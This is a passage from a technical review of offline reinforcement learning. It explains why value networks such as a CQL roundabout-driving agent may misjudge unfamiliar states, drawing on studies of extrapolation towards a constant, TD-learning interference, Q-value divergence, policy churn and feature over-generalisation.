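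Newer methods avoid the second network. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, multiply each TD error by the candidate networks' predicted values, then average the products. Because they don't square the TD errors, chance variations cancel out. In the example with payoffs of 0 and 10, the perfect network's errors of +4.5 and −4.5 would average to zero. Their method was the most reliable of those they compared on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Most methods became less accurate, though, as the researchers replaced more of the data with recordings from a very different policy.

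van der Laan and colleagues multiply by the *difference* between two candidates' predictions instead. If one candidate is nearly correct, its difference from another is nearly the other's value error, which is the quantity a researcher would like to know. This version was often more accurate than the method of Liu and colleagues on Hopper and about as good on a second benchmark. But the theory assumes that the data covers everything the policy will visit, which rules out mixed traffic. And *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) reports that a ranking by an observable Bellman criterion can still disagree with the ranking by true value error.

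Another check is whether predictions are right on average. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (van der Laan, 2025) groups states with similar predicted values and compares their average target with the prediction. The network that always outputs 3.5 would pass this check on successful drives, since all the states fall into one group and their average target is 3.5. Van der Laan notes that calibration helps little when the original predictions carry too little information or the data has too little coverage. Both problems are present here, and only returns from mixed traffic, such as those from test drives in the simulator, would expose the error.

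## How networks extrapolate towards an average

The training loss does not constrain the value a network gives to mixed traffic, but the network still outputs one. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended to move towards a constant, close to the best guess a network could make without using the input. A value function that behaved this way would give an unfamiliar state a typical training value, even if it had not stored the value of any particular state.

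### The optimal constant solution

Kang and colleagues call this best guess the *optimal constant solution*. It is the single output f that minimises the average training loss:

f* = arg min (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ),

where y₁ to y_N are the training targets and L is the loss. Under squared loss it is the mean of the targets, so targets of 4, 5 and 6 give 5. For a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, it is the share of each class in the training data. The third loss they used trains a network to predict a mean and a spread, and the constant is then the mean and spread of all the targets.

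The experiments used eight datasets, seven of images and one of text, and tested the trained networks on altered or unusual inputs. For example, a network trained on ordinary pictures of objects had to classify sketches of them. A simple classifier, trained to distinguish training inputs from test inputs, measured how unfamiliar each test set was. The "OOD score" is the average probability this classifier gave to the correct answer on test inputs. It is 0.5 if the two sets look identical and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. Test sets with higher scores tended to have predictions closer to the constant, under all three losses. Networks that predicted a spread predicted a larger one for unfamiliar inputs, so the effect was not just that outputs became smaller.

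The OOD score can be misleading, because a test set of only the red cars from the training set would be easy to distinguish from that set but no harder to classify. The distance to the constant is also informative only if the test sets have a similar mix of correct answers. Otherwise, the predictions could move closer to the average because the correct answers did. For the text dataset, Kang and colleagues kept only misclassified test reviews, which may have favoured reviews with less confident predictions.

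### How the input loses its influence

A layer of a network multiplies its input features φ by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b and applies a simple nonlinear function. The product Wφ depends on the input, while b is the same for every input. For features of the same length, Wφ is larger when they line up better with the weights. For instance, the weights (1, 0) turn the features (3, 1) into 3 but the equally long (1, 3) into 1. Training fits the weights to the features of training inputs, so the features of unfamiliar inputs may line up less well with the weights.

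Kang and colleagues measured this in a four-layer network trained on handwritten digits and a deeper one trained on small photographs. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, Wφ became smaller in the later layers than it was for training inputs, and the difference grew with depth. A smaller share of the features also lay in the directions that the next weight matrix amplifies most.

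They then calculated the network's output with all the features at a late layer set to zero, which leaves only the biases from there on, and found it was close to the optimal constant. An unfamiliar input can therefore lose much of its influence as it passes through the network, leaving an output that is roughly the training average. The same trends appeared in a larger image network, and in networks with and without normalisation layers, which rescale the features.

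The accompanying theory covers the much simpler case of deep networks without biases, trained to separate two classes with an exponential loss and infinitely small steps. When such networks are sufficiently deep and wide, training tends to produce weight matrices that pass on little more than one direction. If an input's features fall outside that direction at any layer, the final output is small. Kang and colleagues hypothesise that unfamiliar inputs do fall outside it, but the theorem does not prove this.

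To study the constant, they add a single bias at the output and prove that it is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples nearest the decision boundary. The bias matches the optimal constant only if those examples have the same mix of classes as the whole dataset. If 70 per cent of the dataset is positive but only half of the examples nearest the boundary are, the bias is zero despite the positive majority. This analysis does not cover squared loss or bootstrapped targets.

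The pattern has exceptions. When Kang and colleagues altered digits to fool the classifier, the predictions moved away from the constant and the features grew larger. They suggest that such changes align the features with the weights. In a network that estimated people's ages from photographs, blurring moved the predictions towards the average, but speckled "impulse" noise moved them away, towards higher ages. The network may have treated the rough texture as wrinkles. A value network could fail in the same way if an unfamiliar state contained an exaggerated form of something that predicted high returns in training.

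### What the average is for a value function

The closest experiment to Q-learning in the work of Kang and colleagues is a network that predicted a reward for each of ten image classes and for abstaining. The correct class earned 1, a wrong class cost 4 and abstaining earned 0. The average reward for choosing any one class is therefore

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5.

As the images became noisier, the predictions approached −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so an agent that took the action with the highest predicted reward abstained more often. This network is in effect a Q-function for a task with one decision, trained with squared loss on actual rewards. The average made the agent cautious because the training data included penalties for mistakes. In a dataset of successful drives, the average would be high, so the agent would be more likely to carry on.

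Suppose a value network has learned training values of 4, 5 and 6, and the part of its output that depends on the input shrinks to a fifth in unfamiliar states. A prediction of 4 then becomes 4.8, and a prediction of 6 becomes 5.2. All predictions lie between these two values even where the true returns are 1 or 2, so the value errors range from 2.8 to 4.2. The average prediction is still about 5, as in familiar states, but the spread is a fifth as wide. The roundabout plot shows familiar traffic as a single line for the average value, so it cannot show this narrowing.

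A Q-network with one output per action has a separate constant for each action, which is the mean of the targets recorded for that action. If the network output only these constants in unfamiliar states, the agent would take the same action in all of them.

Kang and colleagues do not treat bootstrapped targets, but the constant for them follows from the Q-learning target. Let a network output the same value c for every state and action, and suppose that no episode ends. The target for a transition with reward r is then r + γc. The constant that best fits these targets is their mean, r̄ + γc, where r̄ is the mean reward in the dataset. Training stops changing c when

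c = r̄ + γc, which gives c = r̄ / (1 − γ).

With a mean reward of 0.7 and γ = 0.8, c is 3.5, which is the value the flat network always outputs in the simplified roundabout example. If a fraction d of the transitions end an episode, the denominator of c changes from 1 − γ to 1 − γ(1 − d). Treating every twelfth step as an ending would lower c to about 2.6.

This formula describes a network that has never used its input. If a network distinguishes familiar states and loses the input signal only in unfamiliar ones, its output there should approach the mean of its final targets, which can differ from the formula's result. In the chain of states A, B and C, the correct targets for *go* are 8.1, 9 and 10, with a mean of about 9.03. A network that output one constant throughout training would settle at about 8.33, because it would also use 8.33 as the value of the next states B and C, whose correct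 values are 9 and 10.

### Flat values from expert recordings

A Q-function can also become flat in states it has seen. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Q-Aid for Conditional Supervised Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained Q-functions by implicit Q-learning, an offline method that builds its targets from recorded actions only. They then trained an agent to choose the action with the highest Q-value. For comparison, they used the Decision Transformer, which imitates recorded actions given a desired return. The table shows normalised scores on three simulated robots, where about 100 is expert level:

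| Robot | Highest Q-value, expert data | Decision Transformer, expert data | Highest Q-value, mixed-quality data | Decision Transformer, mixed-quality data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HalfCheetah | −4.1 | 91.4 | 52.8 | 36.6 |
| Hopper | 1.8 | 110.1 | 92.1 | 82.7 |
| Walker2d | −0.2 | 109.2 | 91.2 | 66.6 |

The agents that relied on Q-values did worst with the best recordings. Kim and colleagues investigated why using a small task where they could calculate the true values. A car on a line receives a reward of 100 for reaching the middle, and an action of size a reduces the reward by 30a². One dataset contained actions within 0.05 of the best one, and the other contained actions within 0.5 of it. The values learned from the narrow dataset were almost the same for every action in a given state, while those learned from the wider dataset were close to the true values.

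Narrow data can have this effect because values change little near the best action. Suppose an action at distance d from the best one is worth 100d² less. Actions up to 0.5 away then differ in value by as much as 25, but actions up to 0.05 away differ by at most 0.25. A network that ignores the action can fit a dataset of only the closer actions almost perfectly, so training does little to lower the value it predicts for an action 0.5 away.

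In a network trained on expert recordings of a balancing pendulum, the first-layer weights for the action were zero, so the action could not affect the output. An update for one action therefore changed the values of all other actions by the same amount. The narrow range explains why the network did not need these weights, but not why training reduced them to zero instead of leaving them near their random starting values.

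This failure does not require bootstrapping, since the car's values were just as flat when Kim and colleagues trained the network directly on the true values. But the values still varied from state to state, so the network was not predicting one overall average. The experiments concern unfamiliar actions in familiar states, so they don't show whether a network would ignore part of the *state*, such as a vehicle's type, for the same reason.

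Value networks for language models provide another case. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested networks that predict whether a partly written solution to a maths problem will turn out correct. They estimated the true values by having the language model finish each partial solution 20 times. On problems outside its training data, the value network's predictions clustered around the average reward of 40 complete solutions to the same problem. Its average error was 0.161, compared with 0.164 when that average itself was used as the prediction.

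The network had apparently learned how hard each problem was but very little about how well a particular solution was going. This was also true on its training problems, where its predictions were only slightly more accurate, so unfamiliarity cannot be the main cause. An average for each problem is more informative than one for the whole dataset. Value networks can therefore learn to predict averages, but Chen and colleagues do not test whether predictions move towards an average as states become less familiar.

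### Values that grow instead

Some Q-functions diverge instead of extrapolating towards an average. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (Yue, Lu et al., 2023) describes a feedback loop called "self-excitation". Suppose an update raises the value of a recorded action by 1 and, through the shared weights, raises the best value in the next state by 1.5. With γ = 0.9, the target rises by 1.35. The prediction is now further below its target, so the next update raises both again.

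Yue and colleagues combine these effects across the dataset into a matrix and predict that values will diverge if any of its eigenvalues has a positive real part. In one run, they used steps 450 to 500 to correctly predict that the network would collapse at step 605. The analysis leaves out the slowly updated target network, which delays the feedback. In experiments with only 1 per cent of the usual recordings, though, values diverged in all the established offline methods they tested, including those designed to keep estimates low.

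The loop occurs only if an update at one input has a large effect at another. Yue and colleagues found that, in a simple network without normalisation, a change in the prediction at one point could change the prediction at a distant point about 4.5 times as much. With layer normalisation, this influence faded with distance, and values stayed stable in their robot experiments.

The problem also occurs when the agent can collect new data. In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained unusually wide value networks without normalisation on Walker2d, with four updates per simulator step. In 31 of 64 runs, the training error grew so large that an automatic check stopped the run. In a separate comparison, the check stopped 17 of 32 runs without layer normalisation and none of the 32 with it, although the normalised networks earned a lower median return.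 Networks of standard size stayed bounded in a shorter test, even with 16 updates per step.

A network whose values grow during training could still extrapolate towards an average. Bu and colleagues measured values on training batches, while Kang and colleagues measured how trained networks respond to new inputs. If bootstrapping inflates the training targets, their mean rises too, and the network could give an unfamiliar state a value close to that inflated mean.

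Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, propose that networks with high-dimensional inputs, normalisation or bounded outputs tend towards a constant outside their training data, while networks with none of these features continue the trend at the edge of the data. They trained small networks on f(x) = x² between −3 and 3. The output of a network with GELU units, which are common in language models, kept growing on both sides of this range and reached about 1,100 at x = 200. The output of a network with sigmoid units, which are bounded, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Both values are well above 3, the average of x² over the training range, so a network that extrapolates to a constant does not necessarily extrapolate to the average.

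Normalisation and bounded outputs do not fully explain this behaviour. Kang and colleagues found the same shrinking features in networks without normalisation, and their reward-predicting networks had unbounded outputs. How an input is unfamiliar may also matter. A strange photograph still has pixel values in the usual range, whereas an input of 200 is far outside the range −3 to 3.

A third outcome is that predictions stay near their initial values. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) fits a function that rises with distance from a central point, using data from a small disc around it. The paper reports very high predictions outside the disc without layer normalisation and lower ones with it. Combining layer normalisation with larger rewards moved the outside predictions towards zero and below those in the disc. The paper's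 explanation is that a network's outputs start near zero and updates on the data then barely affect distant inputs. The training values in this example are positive, so their average is not zero. However, the true function keeps rising outside the disc, so the high predictions there were not all errors.

### Whether the pattern applies to new combinations

Kang and colleagues name Q-learning as a subject for future work, and none of these later experiments measures how far a Q-network's outputs are from the mean target as states become less familiar. Kang and colleagues' results come from supervised learning on images and text, where each input contains thousands of numbers or many words. The roundabout agent observes only a short list of vehicles, and each entry in a mixed state has a familiar value. Features may therefore shrink much less for a mixed state than for a noisy photograph.

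New combinations can still lie outside the region that the data covers. In *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022) trained Q-functions for an agent walking along a line and found low errors inside or near the *convex hull* of the data, which contains every weighted average of the recorded points. If 1 stands for a car and 0 for a bicycle, the recorded observations in which all four other vehicles are visible are (1, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 0). Any weighted average of these has four equal entries, so two cars and two bicycles, (1, 1, 0, 0), fall outside the hull.

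Li and colleagues also prove, for very wide networks, that the value of a new state-action pair can differ from the value of the nearest recorded pair by at most

C(√(md) + 2d),

where d is the distance between the two pairs, m is the smaller of their distances from the origin and C is a constant. Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood*, extend the argument to a zone around the hull. The bound limits only the difference between two predictions. If a mixed state is close to a recorded one, the network may give it nearly the same value even if the true return is far lower.

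Similar values in mixed traffic could therefore come from a nearby recorded state instead of an average. To tell which, researchers could choose mixed states whose nearest recorded states have very different values from one another. A network that copies values from nearby states would keep most of that difference, while one that falls back on an average would give all the mixed states nearly the same value.

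## How temporal-difference training weakens generalisation

The training method partly determines how much a network generalises from the values of familiar states to unfamiliar ones. Lyle and colleagues argue that temporal-difference (TD) learning pushes networks towards memorising each state's value separately, because bootstrapped targets reflect the differences in value between neighbouring states early in training but the overall level of the values only late.

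### Differences before the overall level

The argument starts with a table of values, a fixed policy and updates that treat all states equally. The *transition matrix* lists the probability that the policy leads from each state to each other state. An *eigenvector* of this matrix is a pattern of values that is only multiplied by a number λ, its *eigenvalue*, when each state's value is replaced with the average value of its next states. If all states have the same value, the replacement changes nothing, so λ is 1. Patterns that vary more from one state to the next have a lower λ, down to −1.

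Take two states, X and Y, where X always leads to Y and Y always leads to X. Any pair of errors in their values is the sum of a shared error, which is the same in both states (λ = 1), and a difference error, which has opposite signs in the two states (λ = −1). Under TD learning, the error along an eigenvector shrinks over training time t in proportion to

exp(−t(1 − γλ)).

With γ = 0.9, the shared error shrinks at a rate of 0.1 and the difference error at a rate of 1.9. After one unit of time, which is about ten sweeps with a learning rate of 0.1, 90 per cent of the shared error remains but only 15 per cent of the difference error. The shared error takes 19 units to fall to 15 per cent.

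Temporal-difference training is slow to correct errors that neighbouring states share, because these errors largely cancel in the TD error. With a discount factor of 0.9, if the values of a state and its successor are both too high by 1, the TD error has a magnitude of only 0.1. If one value is too high by 1 and the other too low by 1, the magnitude is 1.9, which contributes 361 times as much to the squared loss.

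Monte Carlo regression, which fits observed returns, has no such preference. Every error shrinks as exp(−t), so 37 per cent of each remains after one unit. Suppose X gives a reward of 1.9 and Y gives none, which makes the true values 10 and 9, and both estimates start at 0:

| | X | Y |
|---|---:|---:|
| True value | 10 | 9 |
| Monte Carlo after one unit of time | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| TD learning after one unit of time | 1.3 | 0.5 |

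The Monte Carlo estimates for X and Y are too low but already in the right proportion. The TD estimate for X is almost three times the one for Y, although X's true value is only 11 per cent higher. A network that bootstraps from such estimates has to distinguish X from Y before its targets for the two become nearly equal.

The formula requires a transition matrix with a full set of real eigenvectors, which the one-way chain of states A, B and C lacks. It does apply to the version of Mountain Car that Lyle and colleagues use as an example, in which a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The value function has an abrupt jump but consists mostly of smooth patterns, so TD learning picks up most of it late.

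This order suits neural networks poorly, because they usually learn smooth functions most easily. When Lyle and colleagues trained networks on rapidly varying targets and then on a value function, the networks interpolated badly between the training states. They also fitted a smooth model to some of the states in randomly generated environments. Training on more states improved the model's predictions for the rest when the targets were true values or returns over many steps, but not when they were returns over only a few steps.

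They derive another effect from training moving the weights in finite steps. These steps favour weights where a small change barely affects the loss. If the targets of neighbouring states have little in common, these tend to be weights where an update on one state doesn't change the values of the others.

### What an unseen state receives

Lyle and colleagues also consider states that never receive an update. They describe the network by a *kernel* K(x, y), which measures how strongly an update at state y moves the prediction at state x. In extremely wide networks, the kernel stays fixed during training, and the value of an unseen state u is

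V(u) = V₀(u) + K(u, T) K(T, T)⁻¹ [V(T) − V₀(T)].

Here T is the set of all training states and V₀ is the network's initial output. The value of the unseen state u is its initial value plus a weighted sum of the changes in value at the training states, with weights that depend on the kernel. Suppose there is one training state, and an update there changes the value of u by 80 per cent as much. If training raises the training state's value from 0 to 10, the value of u rises by 8. If the kernel between the two states is zero, the value of u stays at its initial level however long training lasts.

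Strong links between states can improve predictions for unseen states but also make bootstrapping unstable, as a small experiment shows. An agent moves around a circle of 50 states with a reward at state 25, and the updates cover only states 1 to 40. With a kernel that links only nearly identical states, the model fitted the training values easily but predicted zero for the other ten states, even though an agent there will reach the reward again. A kernel that links distant states predicted those ten values better when the model learned from full returns, but it smoothed over the sudden drop in value after the reward. With TD learning at γ = 0.99, this second kernel's predictions diverged.

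The formula and the roundabout result show that CQL did not work as a pure lookup table. If it had, mixed traffic would have kept its initial values, usually near zero, instead of having values similar to those in familiar traffic. Training on familiar traffic must also have changed the values in mixed traffic through something the two share, such as biases that pull the output towards an average or features that respond to both.

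### Interference in Atari and ProcGen

Real networks change their features as they learn, so Lyle and colleagues measured interference directly with the *update matrix*. Its entries are

Aᵢⱼ = V(xⱼ; θᵢ) − V(xⱼ; θ),

so entry i, j is the change at state j after one training step on transition i, which takes the weights from θ to θᵢ. The update rank counts the independent patterns of change that are more than a tenth as strong as the strongest. For a Q-network, V is the highest Q-value in the state.

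Deep Q-networks were trained on Atari games, and their update matrices were tracked over the first seven million frames. In games with frequent rewards, the rank of the update matrix started low and rose substantially within five million frames, and the matrices came to resemble those of a lookup table. The trained networks showed less interference than networks with random weights. When the agents received no rewards, the rank stayed low. This fits the theory, because without rewards the true values are zero everywhere and the network has no abrupt differences to learn.

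The Atari comparison does not isolate the effect of bootstrapping, though. Any method might treat states alike when there is no reason to distinguish them. Lyle and colleagues also trained fresh networks by regression on the outputs of a trained Q-network, and the update rank of these networks started low but rose during training too. At least part of the rise therefore seems to come from fitting a detailed value function, whatever the source of the targets.

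A second comparison used ProcGen, a suite of generated video games, with ten training levels per game. The agents had a policy network, or *actor*, and a value network, or *critic*. The two shared most of their weights in PPO but were separate in another method, DAAC, so DAAC's critic learned only from TD errors. Early in training, this separate critic had the highest update rank in every game and the actors had the lowest. The actors overtook it only later, if at all. This is also imperfect evidence about TD learning, because the matrix records changes in values for a critic and changes in action probabilities for an actor.

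A high update rank does not rule out similar values in unseen states. Suppose a network has 100 training states, all with a learned value of 10, and each update moves every other state by 5 per cent as much as the updated one. The update matrix then has one pattern of strength 5.95, in which all states move together, and 99 patterns of strength 0.95. All of them pass the one-tenth threshold, so the update rank is 100, the same as for a lookup table. But if an unseen state also moves by 5 per cent with each update, the kernel formula gives it a value of

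10 × (100 × 0.05) / 5.95 = 8.4.

Each training state contributes little, but there are many, and their contributions are all in the same direction. A network could therefore count as memorising by Lyle and colleagues' measure and still give unseen states values close to those of familiar states, as in the roundabout experiment. Neither the rank alone nor a plot of average values can show whether this happened.

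The timing of interference could also matter. If interference is strong at first and then fades, an unseen state's value changes with the others early in training and then stops changing. Since TD learning gets the overall level of the values right only late in training, the unseen state's value would probably be too low in a task with positive rewards. In the roundabout experiment, the values before crashes were too high, so this explanation is unlikely unless some interference continued to the end of training.

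### Training a fresh network on the result

If the problem is the order in which TD learning reveals the value function, a network trained only on the finished function should not have that problem. Lyle and colleagues tested this with *distillation*, which trains a new network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of an already trained one (the teacher).

In four Atari games, student networks learned from teacher Q-networks that had trained for 50 million frames. One group of students learned the teacher's values for all actions, and another learned to copy the teacher's actions. Both kinds of student changed their actions less than the teacher did when the researchers added noise to the image or blended two images. The students that copied actions were the most consistent and matched or nearly matched the teacher's score in three of the four games.

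On ProcGen, the students copied the action probabilities of PPO agents. Their generalisation gap was no larger than their teachers', and in many games it was smaller. Scores on new levels improved noticeably in five games, including *bigfish* and *climber*. Unlike their teachers, the students started from new weights, trained on fixed targets and did not bootstrap. Lyle and colleagues credit both the fixed targets and the absence of TD updates, but the experiment does not separate their effects.

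None of these tests measures value error in unseen states. Noise tests measure whether the agent's choices are stable, but a stable choice can still be wrong. The ProcGen students did not learn values.

Distillation also cannot supply information that the teacher lacks. If a teacher outputs 3.5 for every state in a dataset of successful drives, as in the simplified roundabout example, its student will learn to do the same, and neither will predict the crash. Distillation would be more likely to help if the teacher's values were accurate in familiar traffic and varied with the danger there. A fresh student network might then learn a rule about approaching vehicles that also works for mixed traffic.

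### Why the best action keeps changing

Each update to a deep Q-network changes its values for many states outside the current batch, which a lookup table would leave unchanged. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often one update changes the *greedy action*, the one with the highest Q-value. In a standard agent on 15 Atari games, an update on 32 transitions changed it in about 9 per cent of the sampled states. At that rate, the greedy action would change about a million times in each state over ten million updates. In a larger agent with a different design, the figure was about 6 per cent. The researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10 per cent of states, and the median guess was 1,000.

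Churn can occur even when interference is weak, because churn counts changes in the greedy action, while the update matrix measures changes in value. Suppose the best two actions in a state have values of 9.00 and 8.99. If an update elsewhere lowers the first by 0.02, the greedy action changes, but the highest value falls only from 9.00 to 8.99. The change counts fully as churn but barely registers in the update matrix. Consistent with this, Schaul and colleagues found much less churn with a learning method that widens the gaps between action values.

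Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, give the size of these side effects. For a small step, the change at another state is roughly

step size × K × TD error,

where K is the kernel between the two states and the TD error is the one at the updated state. Even a small K can produce a change of 0.02 if the error is large enough.

Churn can also occur with a high update rank when the side effects are large but irregular. If an update on X raises X by 1 and lowers Y by 0.5, while an update on Y raises Y by 1 and X by 0.5, the update matrix still has full rank, because rank counts independent patterns and does not measure their strength. A network with a high update rank is therefore "like a lookup table" only if the off-diagonal entries are also small.

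We can infer little from churn about whether TD learning weakens generalisation. Schaul and colleagues let agents train normally for 50 million frames, then fixed the data or replaced the bootstrapped targets with actual returns. Churn stayed similar in both cases. It dropped sharply only when they froze most of the network and trained a linear function on top. They conclude that the likely cause is noisy training of a deep network in which every update can affect every state. But the networks in the test with actual returns had already learned from bootstrapped targets, so their features may still have reflected TD training.

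### Evidence from fixed datasets

The Atari and ProcGen agents all collected their own data, whereas CQL learns from a fixed dataset. The closest evidence for that setting comes from Bengio and colleagues, who trained networks on recordings of an expert agent playing three Atari games. They updated each network on one moment of a game and measured how much the TD loss improved at moments up to 30 steps before or after. The improvement under Q-learning was less than a tenth as large as under regression on returns or on the expert's values. Q-learning also produced less improvement on fixed recordings than in agents that played the games themselves.

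This measure depends partly on the size and direction of the errors at the neighbouring moments, as well as on how far an update spreads. A second test avoids this by comparing the directions in which training on different moments would change the weights. Bengio and colleagues varied a parameter λ (unrelated to the eigenvalue) that controls how much the targets rely on bootstrapping. At 0, the targets use the prediction at the next step, and near 1 they approach the observed return. In recordings of Ms. Pac-Man, neighbouring moments changed the weights in more similar directions as λ rose. Because the data stayed the same, this is the best evidence here that bootstrapping itself weakens interference in offline training.

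They suggest that part of the cause is inconsistent errors between neighbouring predictions. With no rewards and no discounting, the value sequences 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 both have TD errors of size 1. In the first, every value should rise towards the next, so one update can improve all of them. In the second, some values should rise and others fall, so an update that moves them all in the same direction improves only half.

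The link between interference and performance in new situations is weaker. In the value-based experiments of Bengio and colleagues, low interference was associated with larger generalisation gaps only when there was enough data. Across all dataset and network sizes, the trend was too weak to be clear, and the amount of training data explained most of the gap.

Reducing interference can even help an offline agent on its own task. Tang and Berseth added a penalty for changing the values of states outside the current batch. With implicit Q-learning, average scores rose in five of six maze tasks, although several gains were small compared with the uncertainty. With another offline method, average scores also rose in both tasks where a robot hand manipulates a pen. These tests used the same tasks as the recorded data came from, so they do not show how the penalty affects values in new kinds of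 state.

### Newer results that limit the account

TD training does not always make networks more like a table. Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, trained agents on sequences of different tasks. The rank of the kernel matrix gradually fell, updates on different states became more alike, and churn grew. On a single Atari game, by contrast, the update rank rose. The kernel matrix differs from the update matrix, which also includes the effects of the optimiser, but the changing tasks are probably the more important difference. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity* (2026) attributes this kind of loss of the ability to learn to shifting data and shifting bootstrapped targets. With a fixed dataset, only the targets shift.

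TD learning does not always generalise worse than learning from full returns (Monte Carlo learning). Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, trained agents to move boxes on a grid. In one task, the agents practised moving boxes between neighbouring quarters of the board and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. The starting positions and goals were familiar, but the pairing was new. Across their experiments, TD methods did slightly better than Monte Carlo methods, but network size mattered much more than the choice of method. Larger critics reduced the generalisation gap for both.

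This result is encouraging for new combinations, but the task favours bootstrapping because an agent can reach the diagonal quarter by joining two familiar moves, and bootstrapping passes values from one to the other. Mixed traffic may have no familiar intermediate state to pass values through. Similarly, the grid agents' performance fell quickly as the number of boxes grew, and even TD methods could fail when an agent left boxes spread across several quarters, an arrangement it had never seen in training.

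There is also a theoretical case in which a network learns useful features from early bootstrapped targets. *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) constructs tasks in which the value depends on hidden quadratic combinations of the observed numbers. It proves that a two-layer network can start to learn those combinations from a single TD update, even when the value estimates in the targets are still inaccurate. Training the whole network improves its predictions more than training only the output layer. Values for earlier steps of the task, which give no reward, can then be learned from the imperfect values of later steps.

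The proof depends on favourable conditions: each time step has its own network, the agent collects new random data for every update, and the next observation is almost independent of the current one. The main guarantee for repeated updates also allows a leftover error that is the same for every action. It does not affect which action looks best, but it can leave the predicted return far too high or too low. Li and colleagues therefore show that TD learning can find good features and a good policy in these tasks, but not that the level of the values will be right.

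Even if Lyle and colleagues are right, the roundabout recordings may not have encouraged memorisation. If CQL learned only from successful drives with similar rewards, the true values would have varied little between states, leaving few abrupt differences to fit. The network would then resemble the Atari agents that received no rewards, whose updates continued to change the values of many states together.

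## When the network represents different states alike

A value network can also give mixed traffic a value similar to that of the traffic in its training data because it hardly distinguishes the two. This is *over-generalisation*, in which the network applies the value of seen inputs to unseen inputs whose true value differs. It can happen even if the network has not stored values for individual states and its output has not moved towards an average.

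### Similar features force similar values

The last layer of a Q-network usually computes a weighted sum. The earlier layers turn a state s and an action a into a list of numbers, the features φ(s, a), and the last layer multiplies them by its weights w and adds up the results:

Q(s, a) = w · φ(s, a).

For the same action in another state u, the difference in value is

|Q(s, a) − Q(u, a)| = |w · (φ(s, a) − φ(u, a))| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖φ(s, a) − φ(u, a)‖,

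where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The two values can therefore differ by at most the length of w times the distance between the features. A bias at the output would cancel out.

Suppose w = (3, 1), with length about 3.16. A familiar state has the features (3, 1) and a return of 10, which the network predicts correctly. An unseen state has almost the same features, (3.1, 0.9), but a return of only 2. The distance between the features is 0.14, so the predicted values can differ by no more than 0.45. The network predicts 10.2 for the unseen state, which is 8.2 too high. To give both states their correct values without changing the features, w would have to change to (−17.5, 62.5), which is about 20 times as long. The loss would push the two states' features apart only if both states were in the training data.

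Two states can have similar values but different features. A state with the features (2, 4) also has a value of 10, although its features are 3.16 away from (3, 1). Researchers therefore have to compare the features directly to find out whether they overlap.

Overlap is also how a network generalises correctly. In the two-jointed arm task of Weltevrede and colleagues, rotating the whole arm leaves the optimal values unchanged, so a network should treat the rotated states alike. When they trained networks on values that broke this symmetry, returns in new orientations fell as the values became more pessimistic. On the roundabout, swapping two cars in the observed list should leave the value unchanged, but replacing a car with a bicycle may change it.

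### A possible shortcut on the roundabout

The network could represent mixed traffic and familiar traffic alike because of a shortcut in the training data, though Duan and colleagues did not test this hypothesis. Apart from the agent's own car, all the visible vehicles in a training state have the same type, so one vehicle's type is enough to identify the rest. Speed also indicates type, since the cars are much faster than the bicycles. A network could therefore predict well in training using information about a single vehicle.

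Let x₁ to x₄ be 1 for a car and 0 for a bicycle. Suppose that, with everything else equal, the correct value is 3 among four cars and 4 among four bicycles. Both of these functions fit the training data perfectly:

V = 4 − x₁

V = 4 − (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) / 4.

They disagree once the traffic is mixed:

| Vehicles, in order | Uses the first vehicle | Averages all four |
|---|---:|---:|
| Car, car, car, car | 3 | 3 |
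| Bicycle, car, car, car | 4 | 3.25 |
| Bicycle, bicycle, car, car | 4 | 3.5 |
| Bicycle, bicycle, bicycle, car | 4 | 3.75 |
| Bicycle, bicycle, bicycle, bicycle | 4 | 4 |

If the true return among two cars and two bicycles is 2, both functions overestimate it, but their values stay within the familiar range. If the first vehicle is a car half the time, both also average 3.5 in mixed traffic, the same as in training. The plot for CQL compares averages, so it could not reveal either shortcut.

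A linear model that started with equal weights would learn to average the four types, because the types are identical in every training example, so their weights receive identical updates. What a deep network would learn is harder to predict, because it starts from random weights and also receives positions and speeds. It might ignore vehicle type altogether.

To test the hypothesis, researchers could take a recorded all-car state, change one vehicle at a time to a bicycle, and track the features and the value of each action. Four vehicles allow only 16 combinations of cars and bicycles. If the network relies on one vehicle, the features and values should jump when that vehicle changes and barely change when the others do. If it averages the types, they should move gradually. If it ignores type, they should not move. The speed should change along with the type, because a bicycle moving at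 the speed of a car would be unfamiliar for a different reason. Changing type and speed separately could then show which one the network uses.

Duan and colleagues did something similar with their diffusion model in StarCraft. They kept the current state fixed and changed the unit types, which the model received as a separate input. The model predicted that short-range units would form a cluster and that long-range units would attack from a distance. Unit type clearly affected its predictions, but the examples change all the units together, so we can't tell from them whether the model relies on just one unit. The model also does not predict values.

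### Separating the features of unseen actions

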